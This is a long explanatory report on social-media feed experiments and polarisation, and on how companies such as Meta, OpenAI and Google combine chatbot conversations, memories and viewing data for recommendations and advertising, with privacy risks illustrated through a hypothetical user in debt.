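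Effects this small are expensive to measure. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, but only 3,739 people answered the last survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, which makes it less likely that dropouts biased the result.

### An experiment that also changed the recommender

In the experiments so far, researchers changed the feed and looked for effects on users. But a recommender system learns from what users do, so an experiment can change the system as well. This probably happened in the Chinese campaign of celebrity sleep reminders, which kept people up later.

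The campaign ran for about a week in the spring of 2022. It raised the ranking of reminder videos for each user only until that user had received one, so each person got at most one boosted video. The average user of the platform sees about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues followed 200,000 users. In the campaign group, 18.5% received a reminder, compared with 2.3% in the control group. Overall use rose by about 2% during the campaign and stayed about 1% higher for the next six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

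A single short video seems unlikely to have held people's attention for two months. Changes in the feed fit Luo and colleagues' view that the recommender had learned from the campaign. After the campaign, it recommended more videos about games, anime and sport, and relatively less current-affairs news. The categories that gained most tended to be those celebrity fans already watched. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, didn't change.

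The researchers couldn't inspect the recommender, so this remains an inference. Some of their evidence for it is weak. They argue that the system learned most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between those users and others weren't statistically significant. They also didn't measure anyone's opinions, so the experiment shows lasting effects on use and the mix of videos, not persuasion.

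Even so, it suggests another way a feed's influence can outlast the original change. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lasting influence to the accounts people follow. On the Chinese platform, the influence apparently persisted through what the recommender had learned, even if the user did nothing to preserve it.

This also complicates the browser-extension experiments. While the extension rearranged posts, the platform probably kept adjusting its recommendations based on participants' reactions. If someone saw fewer hostile posts and so replied to fewer, X's ranking might have started to supply fewer of them. Over several months, the measured effect could therefore include changes in X's own recommendations as well as the researchers' changes.

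### Why the results differ

The results of the experiments on X and on Meta's platforms are compatible. Guess and colleagues found no measurable political effect when they switched the ranking off on Meta's platforms, and Gauthier and colleagues found none when they did the same on X. Gauthier and colleagues did find an effect when they switched the ranking on, which the Meta experiment didn't test. Switching it on might have affected Facebook users too, or Facebook's feed in 2020 might have lacked the slant that X's had in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues say that researchers still need evidence about the effect of switching algorithms on at other platforms.

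The effect also depends on what replaces the ranked feed. When participants on X switched the algorithm off, they saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and fewer from liberal activists. These changes could push opinions in different directions, so their effects could partly cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues instead targeted posts they expected to cause hostility. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks a similar difference in what the experiments changed is the most likely reason its results differ from Meta's.

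The choice of outcome explains some of the remaining differences. Switching on X's algorithm affected opinions about a war and a criminal investigation but not feelings about political parties, which may be harder to change because many people have held them for years. But the Meta experiments also measured political attitudes and found no change, so the choice of outcome can't explain all the differences.

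Gauthier and colleagues' null result on party feelings is also compatible with a very small effect. Their figures imply an interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.03 SD for switching the algorithm on, using a measure that combines party support with affective polarisation. That range includes a change of 0.027 SD, like the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Both experiments are therefore consistent with an effect of about the same size, even though one could be read as showing that feeds affect polarisation and the other as showing that they don't.

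Piccardi's 2.1 degrees is the change in warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar, but it is the change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. That gap also shrinks if people cool towards their own party. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants seemed to become both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant by itself.

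Longer experiments haven't produced clearly larger effects. Piccardi's participants used a changed feed for one week, while Stray's had used one for three to four months by the last survey. The effect may appear quickly and then level off, or the rankings in the longer experiment may have been weaker. No experiment here followed people for years, so none can show what happens to someone who grows up with a ranked feed.

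Browser extensions also can't change the feeds in phone apps, where most social media use happens. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to use X only on the web, and they spent an average of 44 minutes a day with the feed open. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people could keep using the ordinary feeds on their phones, and the new rankings covered only about eight and a half minutes a day across three platforms. Changing everything a person sees could have a larger effect than the 0.03 SD measured with so little exposure.

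Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. Less polarised people might share less hostile material with their friends, and politicians and journalists might write more constructively to reach a wider audience. This is plausible, but an experiment that changes a few thousand separate feeds can't test it. Creators might also learn to produce posts that the software rates as constructive but that aren't. Some of the team are now building recommendation software for Bluesky, a smaller social network, and this could show how such rankings work outside an experiment.

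The effects found on X also shouldn't be applied to all its users. Laspra notes that about 21% of American adults, or some 54 to 55 million people, use the platform. But the 5-point shift over the Trump investigations occurred among regular users who had chosen a chronological feed and then switched to the ranked one. Most users already had the ranked feed, and the experiment can't show how much it had changed them before the study began.

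### Personalisation or a general slant

None of these field experiments shows whether the feed affected people because it used their personal data. X's ranked feed is personalised, but in 2023 it also showed almost everyone a larger share of conservative posts. These posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological feeds. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 54.2% and 52.4%. A newspaper that became more conservative might change its readers' opinions in the same way without using any data about individual readers.

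There are also signs of personalisation. X promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. But Gauthier and colleagues compared the whole ranked feed with a chronological one. To isolate personalisation, they would have needed another group whose feed had the same political slant but didn't use data about the individual to select posts.

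The other experiments have the same limitation. Piccardi and colleagues moved the same kinds of posts down for everyone, and when they added posts, they matched them only to the user's political side. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Add News matched articles to each person's interests, but no group received the same news without the matching. These experiments are evidence that the type of post matters, but they do not show whether the same post is more persuasive when a system has chosen it for a particular person.

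An online experiment comes closer to testing this. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (2026) describes how Jason Burton and colleagues had 500 Americans react to 72 short posts. They then showed 1,000 other people three posts on each topic and asked about their beliefs before and after. Some saw the posts that had drawn the most reactions of any kind, and others saw posts that their own political side had approved of. This second group ended up with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than people who saw any other selection, though they rated the posts as more insightful.

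Even this doesn't quite isolate personalisation, because the two selections also differed in whether they counted all reactions or only approval. The researchers used just one fact about each person, their political side, and measured beliefs straight after people read a handful of posts. A real feed uses thousands of past actions and may influence someone for years.

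## How companies join chat records with feed activity

The feeds in these experiments drew on what people did on one platform. A company that also runs a chatbot can use what people tell the chatbot to shape their feeds, and use their feed activity to shape the chatbot's answers. Most of the evidence for this comes from company policies and announcements, which describe what the companies allow themselves to do but don't show whether they do it.

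### Meta's use of chats to choose posts and adverts

In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and adverts it shows them. The best known of these features is Meta AI, a chatbot inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that more than a billion people use each month. The change took effect on 16 December 2025 and covers typed and spoken conversations. Meta doesn't use conversations from before that date, according to MacRumors (2025).

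Meta says that someone who chats about hiking might then see recommendations for hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or adverts for hiking boots. It compares the chat to liking a page about hiking. Christy Harris, Meta's privacy and data-policy manager, told reporters that a family planning a holiday, for example, might see more travel videos and hotel adverts (Roytburg, 2025, *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*).

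In both examples, asking about a subject is treated as a sign of interest in it. That is reasonable for hiking, but if Denise asks Meta AI about a loan at 34% interest, she may want one answer and no more reminders. A system that treats her question as a sign of interest could recommend more videos about debt. If she then watched them, her viewing data would seem to confirm that she was interested.

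Meta confirmed to MLex, a regulatory news service, that users can't opt out. They can limit adverts on certain topics, block advertisers one at a time and adjust their feeds, but they can only keep their conversations out of the system by not using Meta AI. In *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Naidu (2025) compared versions of Facebook's privacy policy for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks such changes. The new version lets Meta record what other people tell its AI about a user, so avoiding Meta AI may not be enough. If Denise's husband asked Meta AI how to help a wife with money trouble, the policy would let Meta keep what he wrote, though it's unclear whether Meta would connect it to her account.

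Users have some control over which apps share data. Meta combines conversations only across accounts that a user has linked in its Accounts Center. If Denise hasn't linked her WhatsApp account, what she tells Meta AI on WhatsApp won't affect her Instagram feed.

The change did not initially apply in the UK, the European Union or South Korea, according to MLex and The Independent. In its announcement, Meta said only that the change would apply in "most regions" and that it hoped to extend it everywhere soon.

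Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Roytburg that people confide in chatbots because of an "illusion of privacy". She fears that chatbots will start nudging people to reveal things that make them easier to target. She also worries that advertising gives Meta another reason to keep people talking. The announcement doesn't show that Meta AI nudges people this way, but Meta has trained other chatbots, its Instagram and WhatsApp characters, to be more engaging, so the worry about long conversations has some basis. According to Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*, a coalition of 36 privacy, consumer and civil rights groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate the policy and suspend the practice.

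### What the sensitive-topics rule covers

Meta promises not to choose adverts using what people tell its AI about seven topics: their health, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs, race or ethnicity, sexual orientation and membership of a trade union. Some readers of the news will have thought the promise was broader. TechYes' *Meta ai chats personalized advertising*, a copy of a report by The Verge, says Meta won't use such conversations to personalise "content", which would include recommended posts. But it quotes Harris only as saying that Meta's existing policies on sensitive information would continue to apply.

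Advertising is the only use those policies rule out. Meta says in its *Privacy Policy* (2025) that it personalises its products, including the Facebook and Instagram feeds, with "information with special protections" that people choose to provide, but does not use this information "to show you ads". The policy also lists conversations with Meta's AI among the data it uses for personalisation. So if a remark in a chat counts as information the user chose to provide, which seems the natural reading, Meta may use a conversation about someone's health to recommend posts. The July 2026 version still names both feeds among the things Meta personalises, according to a side-by-side comparison by the monitoring service ConductAtlas.

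Money isn't one of the seven topics, so Meta's promise doesn't stop it from using Denise's debt or her reduced hours to choose adverts. If she also wrote that worry was keeping her awake, Meta couldn't use that health conversation to show her adverts for sleeping aids, but it could recommend videos about insomnia. Watching those videos would create viewing data on the same subject, and the promise would protect her less if Meta treated that viewing as an ordinary interest.

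### OpenAI's short-lived video feed

Meta added a chatbot to its feeds. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, added a feed on 30 September 2025 when it released Sora, an app for short AI-generated videos that competed with TikTok and YouTube for viewers (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'*).

Sora could use a person's ChatGPT history to rank videos unless the person turned this off. Digital Watch's *How OpenAI designs Sora's recommendation feed for creativity and safety* described this use early on, and OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) still included it. The other signals, such as likes, comments, followed accounts and rough location, were typical of feeds. OpenAI wrote that it "may consider" ChatGPT history, which doesn't show how much the history affected rankings, if at all.

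OpenAI said it designed the ranking of Sora's feed to favour creativity over passive scrolling. Users could also describe what they were in the mood to see. This could have tested whether people get a better feed by describing what they want, but OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026.

### Feed activity in Meta's chatbots

Meta's December 2025 policy also lets the company use data from the feed in its chatbot. Meta may personalise its AI using the kinds of content people view, how they interact with that content, and when and for how long they use its apps. If Denise's hour of videos had been on Instagram, Meta AI could have taken her interest in debt into account before she mentioned it. Naidu found that the same revision removed the explanation of what influences the Facebook feed and details of the information Meta uses to choose adverts.

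In June 2026 Meta extended this to people's activity on other businesses' websites. Many businesses tell Meta what their customers do there, such as the games they play or the things they buy. Meta had used this information to choose adverts. In *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026), it announced that it would also use the information to personalise feeds and AI answers. Someone who has bought a tent online, for example, might see more videos about camping. Meta stressed that it wasn't collecting any new data.

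The change also removed "Your activity off Meta technologies", a privacy setting that had let people disconnect their accounts from the information businesses sent to Meta. Meta kept only "Activity from other businesses", which controls whether it uses that information to personalise what a person sees. The two settings did different things, although Meta called the change streamlining. Gangwar (2026) points out in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that switching off the remaining setting doesn't stop businesses from sending data or Meta from using it to improve its services. Gangwar takes those services to include Meta AI, so the data could help train it.

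The change was due to start in July in the United States and several other countries. At the end of that month, eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) reported that it had begun. Punto Informatico's *Meta usa i dati esterni per l'AI e il feed* reported that Europe was excluded for the time being.

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as booking tickets as well as answering questions. Muse connects to a user's Facebook and Instagram profiles for context, according to Social Media Today. When it reached the UK on 24 November, Meta suggested using it to turn travel videos saved on Instagram into a holiday itinerary (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Muse to the U.K*).

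Muse has more privacy controls than Meta's earlier AI products. Users can tell it to forget things it has learned. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta also promised a version later in the year that would encrypt each user's data and conversations with a key only that user holds. By default, though, Meta may use the questions people ask its models, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can turn this off.

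### Gemini and YouTube history

Google, which owns YouTube, asks people before it gives their viewing history to its chatbot, Gemini. In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature for paying subscribers in the United States. Engadget's *Gemini can now pull context the rest of your Google apps* reported that the feature was off by default. Users who turn it on can choose which services to connect to Gemini, including YouTube, Search, Gmail and Google Photos.

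According to instructions Google published in early 2026, Gemini can use a user's YouTube activity only if YouTube History is on, and Search activity only if Web & App Activity is on. The user must also let Google keep a record of Gemini chats. A user can switch Personal Intelligence off for one chat, but it comes back on in the next.

If Gemini has used a fact from YouTube in a chat, a user who wants to remove it must disconnect YouTube and delete every chat that contains it. Disconnecting YouTube alone leaves the fact in old chats, where Gemini may find it again, and deleting only the chats leaves it in the viewing history. Even after the user deletes the original item, Gemini's answers may not change for days.

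Google warns of "over-personalization", in which Gemini connects unrelated things. Suppose Denise had watched her debt videos on YouTube and linked her account to Gemini. If she asked for a cheap recipe, Gemini might connect the request with the videos. It would be right about Denise, but it could make the same guess about someone who watches such videos out of curiosity.

### Putting language models inside the ranking

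X and Grok have the same owner, which therefore controls both Grok's conversations and X's viewing data. Bekavac and Mayer found Grok attaching labels to posts. This is evidence that X uses a language model to judge posts, but not that it uses what people tell Grok to choose posts for them.

On Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Zuckerberg described a plan to merge language models with the company's recommender systems, which could connect chats and feeds more closely. At present, a company can reduce a chat to an interest, such as hiking, and give that to the ranking system. A merged model, like YouTube's PLUM, could in principle process the conversation itself alongside the person's viewing history. It might then infer that a user asked about a loan out of worry rather than interest. Depending on what the company trained it to maximise, the model could show that user fewer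 videos about debt, or select the ones they would find hardest to ignore.

### Adverts in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. By 11 August, adverts had launched in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported that they would reach more of Europe later that month. The adverts are labelled and usually appear under an answer. OpenAI says that adverts don't influence the answers, and that advertisers never see the chats, only totals such as the number of views and clicks.

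People sometimes describe these adverts as based on the current conversation, but OpenAI can use much more than that. In its February announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it said it would match adverts to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to adverts. What it may use depends on two switches, which it explains in *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in October 2026:

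| "Personalize ads" | "Past chats and memory" | What OpenAI may use to choose an advert |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No effect | The current chat, and basic facts such as general location and language |
| On | Off | The same, plus how the user has responded to adverts |
| On | On | All of these, plus past chats and memories |

OpenAI's screenshot of the settings shows both switches on. The second switch isn't available to people who have turned off ChatGPT's memory altogether, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls*. However, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that OpenAI asks people to opt in before it personalises any adverts. This probably refers to Europe, because OpenAI says personalised adverts aren't initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

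The current chat and memory overlap more than the table suggests, because with personalisation on, the current chat includes "personalized model responses". Suppose ChatGPT remembers Denise's money trouble and answers a request for dinner ideas with very cheap meals. An advert chosen to fit that answer would indirectly reflect what ChatGPT remembers about her. OpenAI says memories don't inform adverts when the second switch is off, but it doesn't explain how it treats an answer that already draws on them.

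OpenAI doesn't place adverts near sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health and politics. In February it also ruled out "regulated" topics, which might have covered loans, but the rule on the October page omits that word. Financial companies may advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria, so if Denise asked her question on the free plan, these rules might allow a lender's advert under the answer.

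OpenAI has also changed how it says it ranks adverts. In February it said it would show the most relevant advert first. By October it was also taking into account how much advertisers bid. *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* (Battelle, 2026) reports that advertisers have been able to pay for each click since 21 April. John Battelle, who writes about the technology business, argues that OpenAI will now have to change its products to produce more clicks, as other advertising companies did before it. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Battelle bases his argument on how other companies behaved and gives no evidence that ChatGPT's answers have changed. If they did change, users would find it hard to tell, since they can't see what ChatGPT would have answered without adverts.

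### Defaults and controls

The policies differ most in what happens if a user does nothing:

| Company and date | Data used | Purpose | Default | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, from 16 December 2025 | Conversations with Meta AI | Choosing posts and adverts | On, except in excluded regions | No opt-out, but users can adjust adverts and feeds and keep accounts unlinked |
| Meta, from July 2026 | Activity reported by other businesses | Personalising feeds and AI answers, as well as adverts | Not stated in the announcement | A setting stops personalisation, but not collection |
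| OpenAI's Sora, until 26 April 2026 | ChatGPT history | Ranking videos | On | An off switch |
| Google, early 2026 | YouTube and Search history, Gmail, Photos and other services | Personalising Gemini's answers | Off | Users choose which services to connect and can switch the feature off for a chat |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Current ChatGPT conversation | Choosing adverts on the free and Go plans | On | Users can pay for a higher plan or accept tighter limits on the free one |
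| OpenAI, October 2026 | Past chats, memories and responses to adverts | Personalising those adverts | Both switches on in OpenAI's screenshot; not initially available in the EEA or Switzerland | Two switches, and users can delete their advert data |

### The companies' case

Meta argues that people expect their activity to make their feeds more relevant, and that using their chats will help it show them more of what interests them and less of what doesn't. It also says that personalised adverts keep its services free. OpenAI similarly argues that adverts help pay for free access to ChatGPT, and adds that people often use it while comparing products, when an advert might be useful. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that adverts had not affected its measures of users' trust and that people rarely dismissed them, but it gave no figures. Meta also gave no figures for how much chats improve its recommendations.

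Chats could improve a feed in a way that clicks can't, because people can say in a chat what they want. If Denise told Meta AI that she kept watching videos about debt at night and wished she didn't, Meta would have a stated preference that contradicts her viewing data. A feed that acted on this preference might show fewer unwanted posts of the kind that Milli and colleagues found in Twitter's ranking. But in Meta's examples, a chat only adds to a person's apparent interests.

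The convenience argument is easier to accept when the user has asked for help. Someone who tells Muse to plan a trip from saved videos knows which data it is using and can judge the plan, while someone whose feed changes after a chat may not connect the two. Harris defended Meta's change partly by saying that many people had assumed the company already used their chats this way. Even if they had, that doesn't show they wanted it to.

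## What chatbots record about people and what viewing data adds

Policies describe what companies may do with chats, but not what the chats reveal. To find out, researchers have asked people to donate their chatbot records and monitored what chatbot websites send to other companies.

### What ChatGPT remembers

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined the memories ChatGPT had saved about its users. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it. The participants used their right under European data protection law to get a copy of their records, then gave it to the researchers. Most lived in Europe, but 27 were in the United States. Of the 80, 58 were men, and about two-thirds were under 35.

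ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories about 65 of them. The researchers searched the user's message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget" to see whether the user had asked for it. They found a request in only 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked, apart from any requests the word search missed.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to classify the memories. It labelled 28% as containing personal data, as European law defines it, and 7% as containing data that the law protects more strictly, such as information about health, religion or politics. Of the 65 people with saved memories, 35% had health information in them. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks.

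The 28% figure is rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but GPT-4o agreed with them only 74% of the time. The figure may also be too low, because the legal definition covers any information about an identifiable person, and ChatGPT stores every memory under a user's account.

GPT-4o also found psychological details in 52% of the memories, and its labels matched the researchers' much better here, 93% of the time. These details include ordinary preferences and goals as well as feelings such as loneliness. A note that Denise is considering a loan would also count. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological memories, intentions in 16% and emotions in 14%.

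In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analysed a larger sample of 12,112 memories from 766 people and found a similar mix. About 65% were mundane, such as a preference for short answers. Only 84 (0.7%) were highly sensitive, but one of those recorded missed mortgage payments and a threat to repossess the home. Another 703 identified people other than the user, such as a spouse or a child, who had no say in being recorded. Garimella used GPT-5 to label the memories and describes the results as a first pass.

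*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that more than 95% of memories were created automatically. The study apparently used many of the same donors as Garimella's, so its figure isn't independent confirmation. It also found that ChatGPT tended to record passing symptoms as lasting traits. In the same way, the note that Denise is considering a loan may remain if she decides against it and never mentions it again.

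All three studies examined an older memory system, in which ChatGPT saves separate notes during a conversation. OpenAI has since announced a system it calls "dreaming", which runs in the background and builds a picture of the user from many conversations. Counting requests for individual notes won't reveal much about that system.

### What chatbot websites send to other companies

Information from chats can also reach companies that don't run the chatbot. Many websites contain trackers, which are pieces of code that other companies provide to measure visits or adverts. A tracker commonly sends those companies the address and title of each page. Chatbot websites often give each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises it, so a tracker might send a title such as "High-interest loan for card debt".

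Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, mostly from the IMDEA Networks research institute in Madrid, tested nine leading chatbots for *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (2026). Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps sent chat links, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside services, often with an identifier that could connect the data to a person.

According to *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026), five of the six websites sent links to chats, and three sent chat titles, to companies that included Meta and TikTok. Only Grok sent users' actual words and a screenshot, and only when someone shared a chat. ChatGPT and Claude sent an identifier for each chat to Datadog, a company that monitors software for faults.

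A link to a chat can reveal more than its title, because on some services anyone with the link can read the chat without logging in. Grok's chats were readable this way by default. The researchers planted web links inside some of them, and those links were opened from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries. This suggests that something was processing the chats, but it doesn't show who was doing it or why.

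Rijo (2026) explains in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that the team ran its tests in Spain in May 2026, using questions about health, and analysed each combination of settings once. Refusing cookies gave only partial protection. On Claude it stopped the website from forwarding data to eleven advertising platforms, but on four of the nine services trackers kept collecting data. Paying for a subscription made no clear difference.

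*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), a broader test in the United States, found the same problem in smaller chatbots. It covered 42 chatbot websites, including 17 that specialise in health, law or education. Trackers received chat titles from 21 of the sites and the exact words of a prompt from nine. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that exposed what a chat was about, 11 also exposed the user's email address. Bekos and colleagues think the trackers collect chats inadvertently, by reading the page as they would on any other website.

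Private chat modes seem to help keep users' data from other companies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that 17 of 20 chatbots embedded code from other companies, but found no chat content or user identities reaching those companies from private chats.

Meta and TikTok run feeds as well as trackers, so they could use a cookie or a hashed email address to link a chat title to someone's viewing data, even if another company runs the chatbot. Hashing scrambles an address, but a platform that already knows the address can hash it the same way and compare the results. The tests show only what leaves the user's device, not whether Meta or TikTok uses the titles to choose posts.

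### Inferring what people haven't said

Researchers were inferring people's traits from Facebook likes, searches and blog posts long before chatbots became popular. They usually measure the accuracy of personality predictions by correlating the predicted scores with people's scores on a questionnaire. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a system that used more than 3 million job interview transcripts and reached an average correlation of 0.37. Squaring that correlation shows that the predictions accounted for about 14% of the variation in questionnaire scores. Predictions this accurate may be useful for sorting large groups, but they aren't a reliable guide to one person.

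Longer conversations can reveal more. The same paper describes a project that used two-hour interviews with 1,052 people to build language-model imitations of them. The imitations matched participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. But Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested three language models on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences and concluded that the models' ability to infer personality was still limited (*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*). A chatbot has an advantage over a system that reads old text because it can ask questions. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) notes that a chatbot can draw out information relevant to someone's personality.

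The most direct comparison of chats with viewing data is Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). The researchers collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or gender. A language model then guessed those facts from the remaining messages. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong guesses and missed cases, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. When it settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of a person's messages.

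For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google searches, YouTube searches and the list of YouTube videos each person had watched. They tested each record separately:

| Guess | ChatGPT | YouTube videos watched | YouTube searches | Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Age group | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
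| Gender | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The scores for gender are less impressive than they look. Since 174 of the 212 were men, guessing "man" every time would score 0.74.

The videos people had watched gave the weakest results for everything except religion. Zaman and Garimella attribute this to passive viewing, because people watch many videos they didn't look for. A platform's own records are more detailed than the ones these participants donated, because they include how long someone watched each video and what they skipped. Even so, a company that already has someone's chats probably wouldn't need viewing data to guess their age or education.

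### What joining the records adds

Viewing data is more useful for showing what holds someone's attention, and when. It seldom shows why. Chats can supply the missing reasons, along with plans and worries. Suppose that one company owned both Denise's video app and her chatbot, and that it wanted to get as many clicks as possible on adverts for loans. It could work like this:

1. It infers her situation. Her viewing data shows when she watches videos about debt, and her chat adds the lost hours, the size of the debt and the card she is hiding from her husband.
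2. It chooses a message. She may worry most about the interest or about her husband finding out. An advert promising lower monthly payments would suit the first worry, and one promising a quick and discreet loan would suit the second.
3. It watches her response. The feed shows her a video about couples who hide debts from each other and records whether she watches to the end.
4. It updates its estimate and chooses again.

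Invented numbers show how quickly this could work. Say the system starts out thinking that secrecy and interest are equally likely to be her main worry. If it is secrecy, she has a 60% chance of finishing the video, and if it is interest, she has a 20% chance. She finishes it. The probability that secrecy worries her most is now

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

If she finishes a second video of the same kind, it rises to 0.9. If she had skipped the first one, it would have fallen to 0.33.

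Without the chat, the system would have had little reason to test secrecy. Without the viewing data, it would have had to wait for her to come back and say more. She might open the chatbot once in an evening, but she sees about 360 videos, and each one can serve as a small test without her pressing anything.

A model trained on both records to predict clicks might find this pattern without anyone programming it in. There is no evidence so far that any company does this, though some policies in the previous section would let a company use chats for both the feed and the adverts.

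### What could go wrong for Denise

Some of the harm could come from exposure rather than influence. If Denise shares a computer with her husband and he starts seeing adverts for debt relief, he may guess her secret. The title of her chat could also reach a tracker. Private chats and better-designed websites can reduce this exposure, but they don't limit what the chatbot's owner does with the chats it keeps.

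A company could also infer things she has never told anyone, for example that her marriage is in trouble. Deleting a revealing message may not help, since Zaman and Garimella's model predicted people's traits even after the researchers had removed such messages. If the inference is wrong, she can't correct it unless she knows about it.

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, as Zaman and Hoque summarise it, a flow of personal information violates privacy when it goes beyond the social context the person intended. Denise told the chatbot about her debts to get advice on a loan. If the company uses what she wrote to choose her videos, it moves the information to a different setting, even if nobody else reads it and it never leaves the company. On this view, her willingness to tell the chatbot doesn't settle what the company may do with the information.

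The theory is harder to apply to chatbots than to doctors or banks, because people don't yet agree on what to expect from chatbots. One user may be glad that a chatbot remembers a nut allergy from an earlier chat when suggesting recipes, while another may find it intrusive. Companies also influence these expectations. If they kept telling people that chats affect their feeds, people might come to expect it. It would then be harder to object that the practice breaks people's expectations, but it might be no better for them.

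The last danger is that a system makes an offer when someone is easier to persuade. At 11:40 p.m. Denise is tired and frightened, and a loan at 34% may look like a way out. On Saturday morning she might compare it with other offers. Her viewing data can show when she is awake and watching videos about debt, and her chat can show why she might be easy to persuade just then. Of the harms discussed here, this one has the least evidence. Garimella suggests that remembered facts, such as someone's debt or attempt to stop drinking, could affect when a system makes them an offer, but doesn't test this. Joining the records probably matters more for timing than for the other harms, since a chat by itself can leak, support inferences or end up in the wrong setting.

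### How much difference the extra data makes

The second record may often be redundant. Once Denise has written that she owes $3,400, her viewing data adds almost nothing about whether she is in debt. A feed that already predicts which videos she will finish may also gain little from learning why. In Zaman and Garimella's comparison, the best record never beat the next best by more than 0.08, but this doesn't show whether combining them would help. Combining records helps mainly when they lead to different mistakes, because a system can then use each to correct the other. The researchers had the data to test a combination for 212 people but didn't do so.

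Inferences can also be wrong. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare memories with what users had written. It classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing the user and another 14% as following logically. The other 9% had weak support or none, though some of these may have come from uploaded files that weren't available to GPT-4o. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

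Zaman and Garimella's model made more serious mistakes, which followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that someone was male, young or Western. It identified only half of the women as women and placed about half of the Pakistanis in another country, often the United States or Britain. It put nobody aged 45 or over in the right age group. If an advertiser relied on guesses like these, some people would lose their privacy and others would get offers meant for somebody else.

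Watching how people respond doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes. A debt counsellor might watch the same videos as Denise to keep up with what clients are seeing. If she also finished the ones about hidden debts, the system would raise its estimate of the chance that she has some. That estimate would fall only if she stopped watching or ignored the adverts.

The same data could improve the help people get. If the chatbot had access to data showing that Denise had been watching videos that promise easy income from home, it could warn her about common scams before she paid for a course. The feed could stop showing her those videos if it had data about her debts.

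Good answers may also need less personal data than chatbots collect. Dash and colleagues used language models to rewrite 36 questions so that they no longer described the person asking. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a request for strategies for quitting. ChatGPT's answers to the rewritten questions were fairly close to its answers to the originals, and the researchers judged about nine in ten of the new versions to be just as useful. The test was small, and removing personal details wouldn't work for every question. Whether Denise should take the loan, for instance, depends on what her credit cards charge, so she would have to give the chatbot those figures, but not a record of which videos she had replayed.

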